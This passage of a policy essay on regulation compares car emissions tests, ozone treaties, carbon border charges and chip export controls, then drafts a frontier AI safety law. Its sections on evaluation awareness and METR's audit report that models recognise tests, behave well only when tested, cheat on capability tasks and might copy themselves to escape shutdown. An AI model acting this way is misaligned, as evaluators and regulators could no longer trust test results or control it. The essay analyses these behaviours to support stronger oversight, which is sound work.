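Road tests are harder to repeat than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and drivers vary. The EU therefore limited the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count in a test, and at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Carmakers can still design for these conditions, though the range is much wider than in the laboratory. Unannounced tests make this harder, but a manufacturer that fails one has better grounds to call it unfair.

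### When drivers take more risks

Equipment can work as well on the road as in the test and still save fewer lives than expected, because people may respond to it by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that this extra risk-taking had cancelled out all the benefit of the American car safety standards of the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the equipment. Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965 to predict what later death rates would have been without the standards, and the actual rates were about as high as he predicted. He concluded that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians were killed, as one would expect if protected drivers drove faster.

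Later studies mostly found less offsetting than this. In 1981 the safety researcher Leon Robertson compared vehicles that were subject to the standards with vehicles that were not, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years, with no matching rise in pedestrian deaths. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that state laws requiring people to wear seat belts reduced deaths in cars and did not significantly increase deaths among other road users, although the benefit was smaller than NHTSA had claimed.

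The question is still open. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) point out that most studies use police crash reports, which leave out drivers who avoided a crash. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a device changed how often people crash. NHTSA's estimate of how many deaths airbags prevent has this limitation. It affects Cohen and Einav's study less because they used total deaths in each state. Winston and Maheshri have defended Peltzman's idea before. In 2006, they and Fred Mannering found that drivers in Washington State seemed to offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes.

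Full offsetting would require a large change in behaviour. If airbags cut the risk of dying in a serious frontal crash by 30 per cent, drivers would need to have 43 per cent more such crashes to cancel the benefit:

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43

Smaller changes are more plausible, and they matter for AI too. If a monitor stops half of an AI agent's harmful actions, but the agent's owner responds by giving it three times as much unsupervised work, total harm rises by 50 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to track the number of incidents as well as the monitor's catch rate.

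### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In another 2025 study, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules secretly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model remarked more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited its written reasoning to remove such remarks, it broke rules more often. They could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear outside the tests.

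A model can also make a capability test unreliable by cheating. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated the same way, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

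| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Counted as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Counted as success** | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other evidence, including test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

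METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to set a pass mark, because a lower rate of detected misbehaviour could mean that a model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

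### Deception without a deceiver in the company

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so people inside the company knew about it, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves well only in tests. If the developer rewards a model for behaving well in tests, and the model can distinguish tests from real work, then behaving well only in tests earns the same reward as behaving well everywhere. The test results could then mislead both the developer and the regulator.

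A law that punished only deliberate deception would miss this. The EPA's definition of a defeat device is a better guide because it depends on what the equipment does. An AI rule could likewise forbid large differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. It should penalise developers less for differences they find and report themselves, or they would have a reason not to look for them.

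Developers can also create a gap between the model that is tested and the one that is released. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public ranking based on users' votes, but the version people could download was different. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, so this was much milder than Volkswagen's conduct. A regulator would still need to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets.

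### What could stand in for road testing

The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor what models do in real use. This also catches problems too rare to show up reliably in a test. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while ten million real tasks would include about 1,000 cases. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of models inside the company with revealing relevant incidents. Evaluators can also build tests from real tasks, with personal details removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But monitoring raises privacy problems, and it doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people run.

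Developers would use incident reports to tell the government about failures that monitoring finds. As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This is close to a defeat-device rule for AI, but it depends on the developer noticing the deception. Nobody outside the company can check its reports the way scientists checked countries' CFC-11 figures against measurements of the air.

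Independent testing is harder for AI than for cars. Carder's team could get a Volkswagen, drive it on a public road and publish the results without the company's permission. Anyone can pay to use most AI models, but METR also needed OpenAI to provide the model's full written reasoning and a version without some safeguards. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

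In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have secure access to models' internals, training processes, company records and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit offers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and their minimum for frontier AI |
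| **AAL-2** | More confidential information, less trust in the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions still, and a fuller check of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even AAL-4 is defined in terms of deception by a company, like Volkswagen's, so an auditor could establish that a developer is completely honest and still not know whether its model is deceptive. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also examine unintended model behaviour, but the methods for doing so are immature. They also want audit findings to lapse when a model changes enough to invalidate them, with automated monitoring between full audits. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure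 AI and could gain business from the plan.

Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model through training instead of seeing only the finished version. They might notice, for example, that its behaviour improved only on the tasks the developer uses as tests. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after several years so they don't grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need similar rotation and the right to publish or report to the government without the company's approval.

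### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July 2026. From 2028, the law requires yearly audits of large developers' compliance and the internal controls meant to ensure it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must get unredacted versions of the documents developers publish. In the Senate's version, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

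The main weakness is that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An audit can therefore confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised without showing whether those tests predict the model's behaviour in use. An auditor of this kind could have approved Volkswagen's laboratory procedures. The penalties are also small. The Senate's version caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, less than Volkswagen paid for every 500 cars in its emissions case.

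California has begun by regulating the auditors, with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for officially designated auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court may consider an audit that met an official standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

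The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing companies' compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend such waiting periods because an auditor who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to be lenient.

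## Stopping production and use from moving abroad

An audit law in Illinois does little about a developer with no business there, and the same is true of national mandates. If a safety rule stops at a border, unsafe activity can escape the rule in three ways. A company may move its production, for example by closing a steel mill where carbon is taxed and opening one where it isn't. A foreign rival may win sales from companies that comply, as firm C did in the example at the start, without anyone moving a factory. Or users in the regulated country may turn to a foreign supplier, perhaps just by opening its website.

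A rule that covers everything sold in a country, like the American exhaust standards, removes most of the reason to move a factory abroad. But it keeps out noncompliant imports only if officials can tell what is crossing the border.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans and its fund

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Under *Article 4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and ban exports of CFCs to them in January 1993. Members also had to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members.

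The article also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator but not on a cleaned circuit board, which carries no trace of the solvent.

A country that had not joined could still avoid the trade bans if the members found that it met the limits and had reported its data.

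Barrett argues that the bans made joining worthwhile. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) sets out his model in lecture slides. Without a ban, a country that cuts CFCs pays the whole cost and gets part of the benefit, and leakage makes the benefit smaller. With a ban, every country also loses trade with those on the other side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 countries, that joining costs each one 20 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that it loses 1 for every country it can't trade with. If 60 others have joined:

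cost of joining = 20 + 39 = 59

cost of staying out = 60

A country joins only if enough others have. If only 59 others have joined, joining costs 60 and staying out costs 59, so it stays out. Above this tipping point, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Early members could have been left in a treaty with too few members to attract others, but the Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

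The history is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. South Korea, a big exporter of manufactured goods, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, the year before the ban on products containing CFCs began. But almost every country eventually joined, and cheaper substitutes and financial aid also gave them reasons to. Cirone and Urpelainen (2013), in *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, use similar models and find that sanctions can also hinder cooperation.

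The threat was weaker against China and India, which had huge home markets and could make their own CFCs, and neither signed in 1987. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing ones for the extra costs of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries that used little CFC per person also got ten extra years to meet the limits.

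### Oil tankers and shrimp nets

In March 1989 the single-hulled tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The next year Congress required new tankers that used American ports to have two hulls with a space between them, so that a rock could pierce the outer hull without releasing oil. Most older tankers had to be rebuilt or stop using those ports by deadlines between 1995 and 2010. The law covered foreign ships too, so an owner could not avoid it by registering a tanker in Liberia.

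The United States was the largest oil importer, and owners wanted tankers that could work anywhere. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted its own rule requiring new tankers to have double hulls or another design that gave equal protection. Existing single-hulled tankers could still carry oil elsewhere after their American deadlines, and European officials worried that they would come to Europe. After single-hulled tankers sank off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, the IMO sped up its phase-out of single-hulled tankers, and the European Union banned them from carrying heavy oil to its ports.

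The United States had more difficulty with its rule on shrimp nets. A turtle excluder device is a grid of bars inside the net that lets shrimp through but guides turtles out through a hatch before they drown. The United States began requiring the device on its own boats in the late 1980s, and a 1989 law barred shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles comparably. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

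In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States. It accepted that protecting turtles could justify an import ban, but objected to how the Americans had applied this one. They had:

- insisted on essentially the same device, instead of accepting other methods that worked as well;
- given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries about four months;
- negotiated seriously with the Caribbean countries but not with the Asian ones;
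- turned away shrimp caught with the device if the country as a whole was not certified.

The United States kept the law but applied it differently, accepting programmes that were comparably effective and opening talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the measure again and lost in 2001, even though the talks had not yet produced a binding treaty. A government can therefore set conditions on how imported products are made, if it is flexible about the method and treats countries even-handedly. These rulings concerned goods, but most AI reaches customers as a service. Services fall under a separate trade agreement with different exceptions, so the same defence might not work.

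### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union makes many of its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Since 1 January 2026 its border charge has applied in full to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon price. They can deduct carbon costs that the producer has already paid at home:

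charge = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad)

If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide but the producer paid only €20, the full charge would be €120. The actual charge is much lower for now, because European factories still get most of their allowances free and importers get a matching reduction.

Officials can't tell from a piece of steel how much was emitted in making it, just as they couldn't tell whether a circuit board was made with CFC-113, so independent, accredited verifiers have to inspect the factory. National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that verifiers must generally visit in the first year and at least every two years after that. An importer can use a default figure for emissions instead, but the EU adds a mark-up to it, which gives clean producers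 a reason to let verifiers in. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a foreign model is unsafe until its developer gives auditors access.

The main way to avoid the EU's carbon border charge is to send Europe only the cleanest goods. Suppose a company has two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel. One emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 2. If the company switches from sending Europe half of each mill's output to sending all of the cleaner mill's output, the emissions it is charged for fall from 1.25 million tonnes to 0.5 million, but its total emissions stay at 2.5 million. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that EU governments want rules against this "resource shuffling", and that the EU may extend the charge to roughly 200 types of finished goods, such as screws, so that foreign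 companies can't avoid it by processing the metal first.

Importers will not start buying certificates for 2026 until 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect on leakage, but some countries have already changed their laws. Türkiye adopted binding rules for a carbon market in August 2026, as the law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) describes. The EU now lets importers deduct carbon costs from that market and from those in China, India, South Korea and Britain, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026). The deduction gives a government a good reason to price carbon itself, since otherwise the EU collects the money. But Türkiye also has its own climate target, and China's carbon market is older than the charge.

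### When a company complies and when it leaves

Suppose a company earns 100 in profit worldwide, 40 of it in a regulated market, and making all its products comply would cost 15. The company keeps 85 if it complies and 60 if it leaves the market, so it complies. If the regulated market yields only 10 of the 100, the company still keeps 85 if it complies but 90 if it leaves, so it leaves.

The company may also be able to make a separate version for the regulated market. If that costs only 5, it keeps 95, and customers elsewhere still get the unsafe product. Or the safer product may sell badly abroad. If the company complies fully and loses another 30 to unregulated rivals, it keeps 55, less than the 60 it gets by leaving, even though the regulated market is large.

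The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on companies worldwide, similarly argues that a rule spreads when the market is large and serving it separately is impractical or expensive. For AI, whether a rule spreads depends on the safeguard it requires. A developer can easily switch a monitor on for European customers and off for everyone else, but it is unlikely to train two frontier models. A European rule about training would therefore either spread to all the developer's customers or drive it out of the European market.

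### What a border rule can reach in AI

| What can move | What a government can still control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Training sites** | Sale of the finished model | Use inside the developer's company abroad |
| **Internet services** | Business customers, payments and app shops | Individuals who disguise their location |
| **Open-weight models** | Hosting companies and large business users | Private copies |
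| **Specialised chips** | Exports, and licences that continue after delivery | Smuggling and rented computing |

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and make them restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that moves its training site from France to Texas must therefore still comply with the Act if it wants European customers. But the Act does much less to restrain a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own offices in Texas.

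Companies have responded to European rules both by complying and by withholding products. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and returned about a month later. During the block, people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, but a bank is much less likely to run its business that way. In 2024 Meta withheld some new Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules.

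Open-weight models are files that can be sent across borders. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that American companies are increasingly using Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well enough. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Two House committee chairmen concluded in November that such use is widespread but hard to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

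Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States. A safety rule could require those providers to monitor the models, regardless of what a Chinese developer such as Alibaba did. That would cover much of the commercial use of these models, but not someone who runs a copy on private hardware to plan an attack.

### Chips and location checks

Chips are easier to stop at a border because they are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. American export controls on them aim to slow China's progress, not to make AI safer, but they show how much a licence could cover. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented them in other countries. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of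 2026.

In November the Commerce Department extended its export controls to cover remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre later takes on such a customer. A government could use the same kind of licence to require safety monitoring, at least in data centres that buy American chips.

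To enforce such a licence, officials would need to know where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without copying the secret code that identifies it.

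*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) is more cautious, calling the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial" and expecting location checks to produce leads for inspectors but to have significant shortcomings. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that knowing a chip's location does little to identify who is using it. A processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a better reason to add checks on a data centre's customers than to abandon location checks.

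Nvidia's position has changed much as the Californian carmakers' did in 1964. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips, which the chip industry's trade association called "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia had not confirmed his account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign data centres to verify their chips' location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

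The bill, which had not passed by early December, would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect. That would give a regulator much more power over how people use a chip after the sale. It would also give hackers and hostile governments a strong reason to attack the licensing system.

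### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected both sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents.

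The talks are far from producing a common safety requirement. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new chip rule had come out three days earlier, and The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that China called it economic coercion.

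### Acting alone

Opponents of a national mandate argue that it would let less careful rivals take the lead. The American aerosol ban of 1978 gives this argument some support, since American CFC producers lost about a fifth of the world market while Europeans kept selling. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and American companies already choose them to save money. If a law made American models slower or more expensive, more customers would switch to Chinese ones, and the government would know less about the unsafe models in use.

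Supporters reply that rules set in large markets spread abroad, as the American double-hull rule did and European carbon pricing may be doing. This seems right for companies that depend on selling in those markets. OpenAI, for example, could hardly give up its American or European customers to avoid a safety rule. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose, like the company that earned only 10 of its 100 in the regulated market, because it may earn nothing when an American company runs a copy.

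A mandate on sales would therefore work best on the developers that are already easiest to regulate. To keep customers from switching to the others, the law would also have to cover the companies that host foreign models and the large businesses that use them. Exporters would still be unprotected, as they are under Europe's carbon charge. An American developer that had to train its models in a slower or more expensive way could lose customers in Brazil or Indonesia to a Chinese competitor.

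Under Article 4, a country could get its trade back by meeting the limits. Chinese companies can't get unrestricted access to American chips by making their AI safer, so the present controls give China no reason to adopt the same safeguard. The United States could give it one by offering more chips in exchange for safeguards that American inspectors could verify. It probably wouldn't do this while it sees the same chips as a military advantage, and China would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

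## A worked example: drafting a forcing rule for frontier AI

Suppose researchers find a training method that makes AI agents much less likely to break rules. In trials on mid-sized models, it cuts serious violations (such as leaving a test environment or hiding an action from the user) from 20 per 10,000 tasks to 2. Training takes 15 per cent more computing and three more months. No developer has tried the method on a frontier model. These figures are invented, as are those marked † below.

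If the computing for a training run costs $1 billion, the method adds $150 million. A large developer could afford that but might refuse the three-month delay unless its rivals had to accept one too. Since the method has worked only in trials, requiring it would be technology forcing in the National Research Council's narrower sense.

### The draft

Assume that Congress passes the law in July 2027.

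| Clause | Draft | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Coverage** | Developers that spend over $1 billion† a year on AI research, and any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations† | Exhaust limits covered every new car, so no carmaker could undercut the rest |
| **2. Result** | At most 3† serious violations per 10,000 tasks, by any method; patent owners must license the new method at a capped fee | Exhaust limits left the method open, but SawStop's patents limited its rivals' choices |
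| **3. Date** | Monitoring of all agents from January 2028†; the full limit for new models from October 2028† | The 1977 airbag rule had its first deadline after an election, and a new government withdrew it |
| **4. Suspension** | One delay of up to six months†, with an interim limit of 10† violations | The EPA could delay the exhaust limits once, and its interim limits still required converters on most cars |
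| **5. Penalty** | Up to 20 per cent† of yearly worldwide revenue or three times† the training cost, whichever is higher; less for faults the developer reports itself | The fine for an uncertified car exceeded the price of most cars |
| **6. Proof** | A certificate before release or wide internal use; it lapses if violations in real use exceed twice† the limit | Volkswagen's diesels passed in the laboratory and failed on the road |
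| **7. Border** | The same limit for foreign models that companies sell or host in the United States; no certificate until the developer allows testing | The United States lost its first shrimp case partly because it insisted on one device |
| **8. Revision** | An expert panel renews the test tasks every three months† and reviews the limit every year† | Expert panels helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol |

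Clause 2 needs a test that gives consistent answers, or a court could reject it as Judge Peck rejected the airbag test dummy. Suppose testers give a model 100,000 tasks and pass it if they find no more than 30 violations. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true rate of 2 violations per 10,000 tasks will pass about 99 per cent of the time, and a model with twice that rate will pass about 6 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of exactly 3 per 10,000 will pass only about half the time, so a sensible developer would aim for a lower rate.

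The penalty follows from the two-firm example. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion would gain $3 billion by skipping the method, and regulators catch half of all violations. To make skipping it unprofitable, the fine has to exceed $6 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion, which a developer that cared only about profit would risk paying.

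The government would choose who tests each model. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Covering developers or models

A law can define its reach by the model, usually by how much computing went into training it, or by the developer, for example by its revenue or research spending. The two approaches miss different things:

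| | Model-based | Developer-based | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developer, very large model** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Start-up, very large model** | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| **Large developer, smaller but equally capable model** | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |

The third row will probably matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating large developers, partly for this reason and partly because some risks depend on how a company works rather than on any one model. Anthropic's framework combines the two tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or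 whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Clause 1 covers a developer that meets either test, since a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. The 15 per cent scales with the size of the training run, but the testing fee and the three months are fixed, so the government should pay for testing small developers' models. The law could also exempt models no more capable than open-weight ones already in circulation, since delaying them would protect hardly anyone.

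### The proposals of December 2026

The main American proposals mostly specify who may test a model and who may stop it. None sets a numerical result like the one in clause 2.

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 comes closest. Turan (2026) quotes him as saying that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Goel writes in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* that the mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological risks, AI autonomy and automated AI research.

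Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, gives the government less power than that comparison suggests. Baker Botts says that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. A model that broke rules ten times as often as clause 2 allows could therefore stay on sale unless the department could connect those violations to a disaster of that size. Anthropic calls the policies sensible, but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also objects that AI companies might pay the evaluators.

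OpenAI's blueprint, still a company proposal, would require federal evaluation before release. Khan points out that a developer could release its model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Under clause 6, by contrast, a model without a certificate stays off the market. To protect developers from endless delay, the law could let them ask a judge, after 60 days, to order a decision†.

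Khan also warns that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist. The draft should leave state laws in force at least until the tests work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations went further in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), asking that states always remain free to add stricter rules. They also wanted the government, not companies, to set the safety standards, but did not specify what the standards should require.

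In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. No bill seems to have followed by early December.

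Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer might breach a duty of care by refusing to spend $150 million on a method that would prevent greater expected harm. But it might not find out until a court ruled, whereas clause 2 gives it a number in advance. A duty of care can, however, apply to dangers for which nobody has written a test.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the federal AI testing centre a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. Its standards would be voluntary, but large developers would have to report critical incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits twice a year and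 freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan, the bill's co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws.

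### California's shutdown inquiry

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state officials to study whether developers of the most advanced models should have to build in an emergency shutoff. He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In November the officials recommended that the state set baseline standards, require verified shutdown procedures and have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

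CalMatters reports that California's proposal would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, they could order an immediate shutdown, which the developer could then challenge in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed.

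All of this needs legislation. California's legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

A shutdown power would be a useful addition to the draft, because a model may pass its tests and still go wrong. But it would be a poor substitute for a certificate, because by the time officials have compelling evidence, an agent may have copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. A demonstration of the shutdown power would therefore have to include finding and stopping copies that testers had hidden elsewhere, not just switching off the developer's own servers.

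### The case for no new law

President Trump says existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Trump has called fears about AI a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has objected mostly to state laws and to a few companies controlling AI. In December 2025 he said that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and endanger national security, but that a single federal rule would be wise. Earlier that year he accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denies. Huang argued that developing AI in the open is safer than asking the public to trust work done in secret. His financial interest in a rule that made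 every developer use 15 per cent more computing isn't obvious, because Nvidia might sell more chips.

Existing law can punish harm. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But a lawsuit after an attack gives a developer only an indirect reason to accept a three-month delay beforehand. The worry about fifty different state laws supports having one federal law much better than it supports having no law. Competition with China is a more serious objection to the draft, because clause 7 does nothing for an American company that loses customers in Brazil to a Chinese competitor.

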